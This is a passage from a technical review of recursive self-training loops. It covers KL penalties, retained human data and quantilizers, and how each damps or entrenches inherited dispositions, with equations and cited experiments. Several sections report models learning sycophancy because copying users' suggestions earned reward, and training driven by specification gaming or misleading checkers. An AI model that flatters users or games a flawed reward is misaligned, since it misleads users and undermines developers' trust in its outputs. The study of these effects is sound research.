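A larger share of human-written data reduces the starting model's excess over the corpus faster, but it also limits how far curation can lower the disposition below the corpus's level. With 90% human-written data, the excess is almost gone after one round, and even perfect curation can lower the disposition to only a tenth below its level in the corpus.

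A KL penalty would keep a disposition that does not affect reward at the starting model's 40%, whereas retained human text brings it down to 10%. This difference depends on the retained data being human-written. Ferbach and colleagues also allow the reference data to be outputs of the initial model, in which case $q$ is 40% and the excess remains.

A disposition's return to its level in the corpus also depends on keeping the human share fixed. Ferbach and colleagues considered a loop that trains on the original data and every earlier model's output, with fixed relative weights. If there is no curation and each model learns from unlimited samples, the distribution stops changing as soon as this blending begins. Suppose a disposition appears in 10% of the corpus and 40% of the first model's output, and the developer accumulates equal batches. The second model learns from one batch of each,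 so the disposition appears in 25% of its output. Adding that output to the data leaves the average at 25%, so half of the first model's excess over the corpus remains permanently. Accumulating data may prevent model collapse, but in this idealised case it does not return a disposition to the corpus's level.

Real models cannot match their training data exactly. For training loops without curation, Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model that starts near the best available fit to the human data returns to that fit exponentially fast, provided the amount of synthetic data stays below a limit that depends on how good the fit is. The theorem does not cover a model that starts far from that fit.

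### Curation with and without human data

When the training data include no human-written data, nothing counteracts curation. Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round then raises the average of $e^r$ by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the average climbs to its maximum and the variance falls to zero. If the starting model gives some probability to the highest-reward outputs, the loop converges to the starting model's distribution restricted to those outputs.

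Outputs tied for the highest reward are an exception to this loss of diversity. Their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the starting model, because curation multiplies them by the same factor. So even a loop with no anchor can preserve an inherited disposition if the disposition does not affect reward. It ends up as common as it was among the starting model's highest-reward outputs.

With many candidates, a round of curation simply multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds,

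$$p_t(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

which is the optimum under a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1/t$, with the starting model as reference. Ten rounds of curation have the same effect as a penalty of 0.1, and a hundred rounds the same effect as 0.01. In other words, the loop behaves like training under an anchor that weakens every round. This equivalence holds only when all the training data are synthetic and the number of candidates is large, because mixing in human text interrupts the repeated multiplication. Take the disposition that starts at 40% and carries half weight. With no human data, its rate is 2.0% after five rounds and below 0.1% after ten. With a 30% human share, it is 5.0% after five rounds and then stays close to 4.7%.

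Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and curation kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward favoured no class by design, but the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more uneven. This is the covariance effect that Shapira and colleagues describe for sycophancy, compounded over successive rounds. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly even, while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

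Two theorems cover the mixed case, for a loop that starts from the reference distribution. The average of $e^r$ stays above its level in the reference data, so curation still has an effect. The model's distance from the reference data also stays bounded:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,D_0)\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

The bound requires a human share above $(K-1)/K$, which is half with two candidates and three quarters with Midjourney's four. With two candidates and a 90% human share, the proof implies that no output can become more than 1.125 times as common as it is in the reference data. At 30%, this theorem gives no bound. The floor still applies, so no output falls below $h$ times its frequency in the human data. This limits the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(D_0\,\|\,p_t)$, to at most $-\log h$, or 1.2 at a 30% share. Adding human data therefore preserves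 outputs already in the corpus more reliably than it prevents new ones from appearing.

### One end state or several

A model can stay within a bounded distance of the human data without ever settling. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that it settles if the human share, $h$, is above the same threshold, $(K-1)/K$. The distance to the end state shrinks by at least a factor of $K(1-h)$ per round, which is 0.2 with two candidates ($K=2$) and a 90% human share ($h=0.9$). The proof holds even when people disagree with each other and choose inconsistently. The end state depends on the reference data, the human share and the curation, but not on the starting model, unless the developer uses that model as the source of the reference data.

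Below the threshold, Zhao and colleagues left convergence as an open question. In the limit of many candidates, however, they found that any positive human share is enough if the reference data include some of the highest-reward outputs. The end state then has an explicit formula:

$$p^*(x)=h\,D_0(x)\;\frac{Z}{Z-(1-h)\,e^{r(x)}}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r}$ in the end state itself. The formula is the floor, $h\,D_0(x)$, times a factor that grows with reward. For an output that curators almost never choose, $e^{r}$ is close to zero, the factor is close to 1 and the output stays at the floor. If every output has the same reward, the factor is $1/h$ and each output returns to its frequency in the human data.

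Human data also make the result less sensitive to small changes in what people prefer. A purely synthetic loop ends with only the top-scoring outputs, so a slight change in scores can replace them with a different set. Zhao and colleagues proved that above the threshold, a small change in reward changes the outcome only slightly.

People's preferences may change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this to the recursion in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They represent users' taste as a list of weights on features of the output, such as the class of an image. In each round, the weights move slightly towards the average features of what the model now produces. Without reference data, the model can collapse to producing only one kind of output, which users have come to prefer. This can happen with any kind of output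 that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' taste. With a large enough share of reference data, the loop in theory reaches the same end state from any starting point. For fixed preferences and many candidates, Wei and colleagues derive the same formula as Zhao and colleagues.

This loop ran on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images and curation selected 5,000. When users initially preferred airplanes and all the training data were synthetic, the airplane share rose from about 10% to over 95%. When users initially preferred cats, cats became the dominant class instead. With half the training data real, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. With 90% real, the classes stayed close to even under both initial preferences.

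The purely synthetic runs are good evidence that the outcome can depend on the starting point. A second type of image model changed in the same way but more slowly, with airplanes at 58–59% after ten rounds in each of three repeats. The runs with 90% real data are much weaker evidence that different starting points lead to the same end state. The real photographs were evenly divided among ten classes, so each class had to make up between 9% and 19% of the data whatever users preferred, which left little room for two runs to differ. Users' taste also moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, about four-fifths of users' original preference weights remained, so the two simulated populations still preferred different things.

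The theorem also does not apply to these runs. Its condition uses worst-case estimates that grow exponentially with how sharply people discriminate between outputs. At the sharpness in the experiments, the theorem guarantees a single end state only if synthetic data make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training set. The true requirement is probably far looser, but the theory does not determine how much looser.

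### Choosing the end state through the reference data

If the reference data largely determine where the loop ends, a developer can choose them to influence the result. Wei and colleagues treated this choice as an optimisation problem, looking for the cheapest reference data that keep selected kinds of output above a stated minimum. The exact end state is hard to compute, so they relied on the floor, which is the human share $h$ times a class's frequency in the reference data. Guaranteeing a class at least 8% of the output therefore requires a reference frequency of at least $0.08/h$.

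In the main test, users initially preferred airplanes, and the aim was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% each. Real images of these four classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as images of airplanes or cars. The table gives each class's share after 20 rounds.

| Reference data | Human share | Cost per round | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
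| Evenly divided | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed set met all four minimums and cost about a third less than the evenly divided set that also met them. Each protected class made up about 24% of the designed set. In a second test, with minimums from 5% to 15%, a designed set with a human share of 39% also met every minimum.

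The four guarantees add up to 32%, so no reference data can provide them by this method if the human share is below 32%. The optimisation found no solution at 31%. The designed set also contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, because those classes had a floor of zero, and nothing in the method stopped them from disappearing. A developer who designs the human data this way protects only what they choose to guarantee.

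The same arithmetic applies in reverse to an unwanted disposition. Halving its frequency in the human text halves the floor, from 3% to 1.5% in the earlier example, which curation alone cannot do.

Human data chosen without such a target pull the model towards whatever they contain, even when curation has gone wrong. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, simulated a company that sends malicious users to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. Genuine users preferred some CIFAR-10 classes to others, airplanes most of all, and the attackers reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. The attack drove the model towards the classes users liked least. Mixing in real photographs brought the class proportions closer to those of the real dataset, but not to the ones users wanted. The recursion predicts this, because its human-data term does not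 depend on what users prefer. Retained text can therefore offset a curator's mistakes about a disposition only where the text is itself closer to what the developer wants.

### How far this carries over to language models

Most of these experiments sort images into ten classes, and the theory assumes that each model learns its training mixture exactly. Wei and Zhang say that limited training or a poor optimum may break this assumption in practice. Results from a small language model show that this can matter a lot.

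Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on news articles in four categories. With no real articles and an initial preference for sports, sports exceeded 90% of the output after ten rounds, much like the image models. But GPT-2 did not reproduce an even mix of categories even when it trained only on real, evenly divided articles. It wrote world news at roughly 37.5% of the predicted rate. To compensate, the team designed reference data that was about 44% world news, far more than the theory required. Human-written articles made up 90% of the training mixture, so the floor for world news in that mixture was 40%. The model produced 14%, just short of the 15% target. The floor on the training mixture therefore carries over to the model's behaviour only as far as the model reproduces that mixture.

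Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found a similar gap in language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They added fresh human posts to the training pool in every round and did no curation. In one experiment, the human data were tweets by US senators, in five mixes from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. The model's final average lean differed from that of the human tweets, which exact learning would have preserved. It was weaker when the tweets were strongly partisan in either direction, stronger when they leaned moderately left, and reversed when they leaned moderately right. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer. Each round began with a fresh pretrained model, so leanings from pretraining may have entered the loop every time.

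Even a small error of this kind can build up. Suppose that training always produces a model whose rate is $b$ above the rate in its training data. Without curation, the loop settles where $a=hq+(1-h)a+b$, which gives

$$a=q+\frac{b}{h}$$

If each round adds an error of one percentage point, the model ends up 3.3 points above the corpus when 30% of the data is human-written, and 10 points above it when 10% is. The human-written text still limits the drift, but the model no longer ends at the corpus's level.

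Unlike image classes, dispositions also appear only in certain situations, which human text may seldom contain. If a model learned each situation separately, the relevant human share would be the share within that situation. For example, suppose that human text makes up 30% of the training set, and that conversations with an AI assistant make up 1% of the human text and 20% of the synthetic text. Human text then supplies only 2.1% of the assistant conversations. Within them, the floor is 2.1% of the disposition's frequency in human-written examples. Without curation, halving a starting model's excess there takes about 33 rounds, compared with two rounds at a human share of 30%.

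Real models do generalise between situations, so this is an extreme case. But Kovač and colleagues found some separation when they trained models on a mixture of Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs. They looked for properties of the human data that predicted how far the quality and variety of the output would decline. Of the 21 statistically significant links, 18 were between a property of one kind of text and the decline in that same kind, and only 3 were between different kinds. A large amount of human text may therefore do little to preserve an assistant's behaviour, good or bad, if little of it resembles the conversations in which the behaviour appears.

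## When does an anchor damp an unwanted disposition, and when does it entrench it?

An anchor pulls a disposition towards the anchor's own level, whichever way training pushes. It damps an unwanted disposition if the loop would otherwise raise it above that level. If the loop would otherwise lower it below that level, the anchor entrenches it, because the model ends with more of it than it would have without the anchor. If training pushes the disposition neither up nor down, a model that starts at the anchor's level stays there with or without the anchor.

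An anchor can damp one unwanted disposition and entrench another in the same run. Suppose that a reference model flatters the user in 10% of its answers and makes up facts in 10%. In each of ten rounds, training moves the log-odds of flattery to 0.3 above the reference model's and the log-odds of fabrication to 0.3 below. If the reference model stays fixed, flattery ends at 13% and fabrication at 7.6%. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after every round, flattery ends at 69% and fabrication at about 0.5%. The fixed anchor therefore prevents most of the rise in flattery, but also most of the fall in fabrication.

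### Fixed and updated reference models

These figures follow from the log-odds rule for the penalised optimum, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives. A push of 0.3 corresponds to a reward gap of $0.3\beta$. The rule does not depend on the model's position at the start of a round, so ten rounds with a fixed reference and an unchanged reward end where one full round would. If the reference is updated after each round, every round adds another 0.3, for a total of 3.

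| Starting rate | Push | Reference updated each round | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up | 69% | 13% |
| 10% | Down | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| 90% | Up | 99.5% | 92% |
| 90% | Down | 31% | 87% |

The last row is the worst case for a developer who wants to remove a disposition. Ten rounds of steady pressure would have brought it from 90% to 31%, but the fixed reference keeps it at 87%.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the updated case. With a penalty for leaving the current model, each step multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its score, and these factors compound. Occasional resets fall between the fixed and updated cases, since the total shift is 0.3 times the number of reference models used. One reset halfway through the ten rounds gives 16.8% or 5.7%. Resetting the reference can therefore help a model escape a bad starting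 point, but it weakens protection against a bad reward by the same amount.

The rule is exact when all responses with the disposition earn one reward and all other responses earn another. When rewards vary within these two classes, the final rate can fall outside the range between the anchor's level and the unanchored result. This happened in the earlier example of a mistaken user, where one correction in ten earned a very high reward. With a vanishing penalty, training would end with no agreement, but a strong penalty weakened the influence of the rare high rewards so much that agreement rose slightly above the reference model's 50%.

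### Models that start away from their anchor

An anchor can undo a developer's earlier reduction of an unwanted disposition. If fine-tuning has cut fabrication from 10% to 2%, but the next stage uses the older model as its reference and a reward that cannot detect fabrication, the optimum under the KL penalty returns to 10% through the anchor alone. Retained human text can have the same effect, as the earlier example of a model at 2% showed. For the KL penalty, using the improved model as the reference avoids the problem.

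Chance can also change an unanchored model's dispositions. Rad and colleagues studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. With eight responses per prompt, the observed rate of a 10% disposition has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The resulting fluctuations, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift, shrink slowly, since quadrupling the number of responses only halves them. This noise can make a disposition drift even when no reward affects it, but a fixed anchor keeps pulling it back.

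### The same rule for retained data

Suppose human text makes up 30% of a loop's training data, and a disposition appears in 10% of that text. Curators choose among many candidates, and a response with the disposition has 1.5 times the selection weight of one without it. With no human data, the disposition's odds grow by half in every round and its rate approaches 100%. With the human data, its rate settles near 32%. If responses without the disposition have the 1.5-fold advantage instead, its rate approaches zero without human data and settles near 5.7% with it.

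So even when curators disfavour the disposition in every round, more than half of what the corpus contained remains. The floor accounts for 3 points of the remainder, and the other 2.7 persist because the curation is mild.

### Evidence from a checker that makes mistakes

Rad and colleagues give the closest published version of the damping and entrenchment rule. They analysed GRPO with an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. The direction of training depends on $J$, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Without a penalty, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero when $J$ is positive and rises towards one when $J$ is negative. When $J=0$, the share has no systematic tendency to rise or fall.

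A penalty for leaving a fixed reference model changes the end state. If $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's share of wrong answers and $p^*$ the share at which training settles, then

$$J>0:\;0<p^*<p_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad J=0:\;p^*=p_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad J<0:\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}<p^*<1$$

If the checker is informative, the anchor keeps errors that training would otherwise have eliminated, but if the checker is misleading, the anchor prevents the model from failing completely. Weakening the penalty moves $p^*$ towards 0 or 1.

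Their experiments set the penalty to zero in every run, so they test only the unanchored half of this result, and the intermediate end states remain a theoretical prediction. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, on about 10,000 Python programming tasks and randomly flipped some of the checker's verdicts. The model's first-attempt success rate on held-out problems rose from about 12.8% to 20.8% with a perfect checker, but only to 13.4% with a checker at $J=0$. With a slightly misleading checker, which accepted 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, it fell to 0.16%. This is the best argument for an anchor, because a small error in the reward's direction removed nearly all of the model's ability within two passes through the data.

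### What it costs to drop a disposition

The two kinds of anchor resist removal very differently. Suppose a reference model shows a disposition at rate $p$ and training removes it completely, leaving the other responses in their original proportions. Each remaining response becomes more likely by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, so the log-ratio in the KL divergence is the same for every response the model still gives:

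$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\ln(1-p)$$

This KL divergence is 0.105 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for a disposition at 10%, 0.69 nats at 50%, and 2.3 nats at 90%. The developer's objective subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence from the reward.

By the same reasoning, making a disposition universal produces a KL divergence of $-\ln p$ from the anchor. Spreading a 10% disposition to every response produces 2.3 nats, about 22 times as much as dropping it. The KL penalty therefore penalizes the spread of a rare disposition much more than its loss, and the reverse is true for a common one.

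An anchored model can lose a disposition it started with if responses without it earn enough extra reward. Removing a disposition that appears in 10% of responses raises the objective, compared with leaving it alone, once responses without it earn about $1.05\beta$ more than responses with it. For a disposition that appears in 90% of responses, the gap has to exceed about $2.6\beta$. A rare disposition survives a KL penalty mainly because responses without it do not earn more reward, and the penalty contributes little to its survival.

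The penalty from training on retained data has no such limit. Training on human text minimises the average of $-\ln\pi$ over that text. Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence in the other direction, from the human distribution to the model. If a pattern appears in a fraction $q$ of the text and the model's rate for it is $a$, the loss includes a term $q\ln(1/a)$, which grows without bound as $a$ approaches zero. The table compares the two directions for a disposition that the anchor shows 10% of the time, counting only whether a response shows it.

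| Rate after training | Divergence from model to anchor (KL penalty) | Divergence from anchor to model (retained data) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.367 |
| One in a million | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| Zero | 0.105 | Infinite |

The last stages of removing a disposition add almost nothing to the KL penalty, because the penalty is measured on the model's own responses and by then the model rarely produces the unwanted ones. When the anchor is retained data, those stages increase the loss the most, which also shows why curation cannot get below the floor.

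Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured the divergence between a model and its reference in both directions during real training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems until its score on a held-out competition was about to decline. They continued training from that best version, which also served as the reference, with penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. After 100 more steps, the divergence from the model to the reference, which the penalty targets, was sharply lower under stronger penalties, but the opposite divergence fell much more slowly as the penalty increased. The model could still abandon many of the reference's ways of solving problems and concentrate on a few, as long as those few were already common in the reference.

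Some newer methods try to preserve only the good part of the reference model. ARMOR adds one correct answer written by the reference to each group of sampled responses. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that compares the trained model with the reference only among their correct answers, and that is high when the trained model drops a pattern the reference uses. The reference's wrong answers then have no influence, so the anchor no longer supports a disposition that causes errors.

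However, "correct" here means whatever the checker accepts. If a model often flatters the user while solving a problem correctly, the flattery is part of how it behaves when it answers correctly, so the penalty preserves it along with the mathematics. This kind of selective anchor could entrench such a disposition more than an ordinary KL penalty, which penalises dropping it only by a limited amount.

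### Where the push comes from when no reward mentions the disposition

Applying the rule requires knowing whether training strengthens or weakens the disposition, which is often unclear from the reward alone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, gives a way to trace this. A trait "hitchhikes" when it becomes more or less common because it happens to correlate with the reward, even though the reward does not target it. The paper compares this to a Soviet experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

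To express this formally, let $s_t(x,y)$ score how strongly response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the trait at step $t$, and let $\omega_t(x,y)$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's average level is then

$$\Delta T_t=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t,s_t)+\mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

This is the full Price equation. The covariance measures selection, the shift of probability towards responses with more or less of the trait. The second term, transmission, measures changes in the score of the same response. For a disposition visible in the text, transmission is zero, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues is the special case in which $\omega$ is the ratio of the penalised optimum's probability to the reference model's, $e^{r/\beta}/Z$.

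The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control condition, each training prompt included a user's suggested answer, which had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of being right, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. The team ran every condition three times.

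To measure sycophancy, the team showed the model 512 test questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested another. It is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for a model that always copies them.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent from training, that rate stayed near zero. These results make sense if the small model found the arithmetic hard. Responses were also limited to 16 tokens, which left little room to work out an answer. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying earns more reward than guessing once the suggestions are right more often than that, even though agreement itself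 was not rewarded.

The Price equation matched the measured change to within 0.033 on average in every condition. But the equation is an identity, so it holds for any update, apart from sampling error. It also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so it can explain a change but not predict it. The comparison between conditions is better evidence for hitchhiking than this agreement, because the reward function stayed the same and only the reliability of the suggestions varied.

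These runs had no KL penalty. Under the rule, a fixed anchor would have damped the rise, because the initial models followed suggestions much less than the final ones. A second experiment had a small penalty of 0.02 towards the initial model. It tracked 15 features of the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base as the model trained on arithmetic word problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates. A light anchor therefore does not stop hitchhiking, but the experiment does not show how much the anchor reduced it, because there was no matching run without a penalty.

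Rad and colleagues show that unpenalised GRPO favours whichever correct response is already the most common, even when all correct responses earn the same reward. Suppose a model has two correct responses to a prompt, a flattering one with 60% of the probability assigned to correct responses and a plain one with 40%. A response's share grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.52 here, so the flattering response takes over. If the starting shares were reversed, the flattering response would disappear.

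This push comes from the update rule, which has a stronger effect on common responses. The exact penalised optimum would keep the two responses in their original ratio. An anchor therefore damps the disposition in the 60% case and entrenches it in the 40% case. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which removes the advantage of being common. The penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only keeps the model near its reference.

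### Situations that training never samples

The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the prompts in the training set. If a developer trains a model only on mathematics problems, neither directly affects how the model responds to someone who shares a poem, so the rule does not apply to that behaviour.

Soubki and colleagues' toy simulation stores its policy as a table with separate probabilities for each prompt, so an update leaves the entries for prompts outside the current batch unchanged. In such a model, a disposition on a prompt that never comes up in training keeps its initial rate with or without an anchor, because no update changes that prompt's entries.

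In a real language model, training on mathematics can also change the response to the poem, and the penalty does not measure this change. The KL divergence from the anchor can be very small on the training prompts and large elsewhere. How often this happens depends on how the model generalises, which a table of separate probabilities cannot represent. Developers can extend the penalty to other situations by adding prompts for them, even without a reward signal. But if the model inherited a bad disposition in those situations, the added prompts would only help preserve it.

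Training can also miss rare responses to prompts that it does sample. Each run in the sycophancy experiment generated 12,800 training responses, so a disposition that appears once in 100,000 responses would have about a 12% chance of occurring at least once in a run. If it never occurs, both the reward and the penalty miss it, because both are computed from those responses. Retained human text can still act on it, but only if the text contains examples of the disposition or of what to do instead.

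### Quantilizers: an early guarantee relative to a base

AI safety researchers studied a related form of anchoring before it became standard for language models. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility under a goal that may be flawed, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. At $q=1$ it imitates the base, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

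The guarantee holds because restricting the base to its top fraction $q$ and rescaling makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the base's. That limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves higher expected utility.

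The quantilizer's limit on harm depends on its base. If a fraction $e$ of the base's actions do harm, the quantilizer's rate of harm can reach $e/q$. At $q=0.01$, a base that does harm in 0.1% of cases allows a rate of up to 10%, and a base that does harm in 1% of cases allows 100%, which is no limit. The rate reaches $e/q$ when all the harmful actions rank in the top fraction $q$. If the ranking is unrelated to harm, the rate stays at $e$, as it does under a KL penalty with equal rewards. If the harmful actions all rank below the cutoff, the quantilizer drops them, so it has no minimum rate of harm like the one that retained data impose.

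A KL penalty gives no comparable ceiling on individual actions. It limits the average departure from the reference, so a rare, harmful action can still become much more likely if its reward is high enough. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 10% can add only about 1.06 nats of KL divergence. A 0.1-quantilizer is 2.3 nats from its base, yet it can raise the same action's probability to at most one in 100,000. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) argues more generally that methods which add a reward to an imitation term can suffer arbitrarily severe losses when the reward is wrong.

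Updating a quantilizer's base each round weakens its guarantee, just as updating the reference model weakens a KL anchor. If each round takes the top half of the previous round's distribution as its new base, the limit on harm after ten rounds is 1,024 ($2^{10}$) times the original rate. With a fixed base, it stays at twice the original rate. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the choice of base.

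Carey states the dependence on the base as an explicit assumption. The goal leaves out some of what the designer wants, and the demonstrations must lose no more than $k$ on average in the part left out. The quantilizer's guarantee then includes a loss of up to $k/q$. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on how much better than expected an action can be in that part. Without limits in either direction, exact imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

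In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, moving a one-legged robot and playing video pinball. Each task had a flawed stated goal, such as leaning forward instead of hopping. The quantilizers scored better on the true goal than agents that maximised the stated one. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Each task had only one set of demonstrations, so the experiments did not test what happens as the base gets worse.

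### Tests with a poor reference model

A direct test of entrenchment would start from a reference model with a high rate of an unwanted disposition, train against that disposition at several penalty strengths, including zero, and compare the final rates. Huang and colleagues used a similar design but measured mathematical performance rather than a disposition.

With their best model as the reference, penalties of up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in held-out performance. A penalty of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped further improvement. That setting produced both damping and entrenchment, because it blocked useful changes as well as harmful ones. Penalties in ordinary use are at the weak end of this range. Huang and colleagues cite 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model.

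Huang and colleagues also tried using the original base model as the anchor after training had already made the model much better, and performance deteriorated rapidly. The rule predicts a pull of this kind, because the anchor's level was now well below the model's own. They mention the result only in a footnote and give no figures or penalty strengths, so it is suggestive at best. Their checker also rewarded correct answers directly, which pushed against the anchor's pull. A reward that cannot detect a disposition would not counter the anchor in this way.

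## What have experiments on repeated self-training of language models found?

In most experiments, a trait that researchers plant in a model fades or stays the same when the model trains on its own output. Biases already in the model or in the human-written text have usually persisted, and some have grown. The results depend heavily on whether each training round restarts from the original model and on what the human-written text contains.

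### Toxicity and political slant in GPT-2

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when a model's output reaches the web and enters the next model's training data. In each round of their loop, $m$ new human-written examples and $k$ examples from the latest model join a growing dataset, and a fresh model trains on all of it. Suppose that training never moves a bias by more than $\delta$ from its level in the training data, and that this error does not increase as the dataset grows. The model's bias then stays within

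$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of its level in the original human data, however many rounds the loop runs. Since $m/(m+k)$ is the human share of each new batch, this limit is $\delta/h$, the same form as the accumulated error $b/h$ in the fixed-share loop.

The size of $\delta$ depends partly on how the developer picks the model's answers. Suppose two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, while one that samples labels in proportion to their probability keeps the two-to-one ratio.

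Taori and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-2, which completed sentences from the web. They started with 20,000 human-written examples and added 5,000 per round, 80% of them written by the model. Each round, they restarted training from GPT-2's pretrained weights. A classifier rated 23% of the human-written completions toxic, and 14.5% of the first model's. After 13 rounds, the model's rate was still 14.5% with random sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search, which looks for the most probable completion. Beam search also made the text repetitive. The average number of quotation marks, a simple sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theory allowed. With sampling, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

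The steady 14.5% is a little surprising, because toxicity would have dropped to about 6% by round 13 if every model had fallen 8.5 points short of its training data, as the first one did. Taori and Hashimoto suggest that later models, which had more data, matched the dataset's higher toxicity more closely. If so, learning better from human text can keep an unwanted disposition from weakening.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked political slant in the same model, GPT-2. They took 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and had GPT-2 write its own version of each. Before any fine-tuning, a classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning and about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and training on GPT-2's own articles then raised it to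 a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round. The team generated text deterministically, which Taori and Hashimoto expect to be unstable.

Keeping human articles in the training data reversed the trend. After ten rounds, the right-leaning share was 41.9% with 10% human text in every round, and 42.7% with all earlier data accumulated. The formulas for exact learning predict 40.4% and 43.5%, given a starting share of 53.7% and a corpus share of one-third. The agreement must be partly luck, because the same formulas predict no change in the loop without human text, where the share rose by 14 points. But when human text is kept, they predict the right direction and roughly the right size for the shift towards the corpus.

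The team then fine-tuned GPT-2 only on centrist articles and kept 10% of those in every round. Text quality held up, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure of retained data to reduce bias. An anchor should also have this effect when the human text is one-sided. If the classifier rated all the retained articles centrist, a model that learned its training data exactly would reach about 90%. In the first version of their paper, they had concluded that retained data effectively reduces bias, but they qualified this in later versions.

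They also argue that bias growth and model collapse have different causes inside the network. Weight changes correlated with changes in bias for 3,243 of the 9,216 GPT-2 neurons they examined, and with changes in text quality for 1,033. The two groups had 389 neurons in common. Unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 by chance, so the overlap suggests that the groups are largely unrelated. But these are correlations, and the team did not alter any neurons to see whether the bias changed.

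### Gender gaps in biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, by Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, includes the most useful control for the question of inheritance, a model trained repeatedly on human text alone. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. To measure bias, they showed the model a biography and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they calculated the equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference between the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies. They then combined the 28 gaps using their root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

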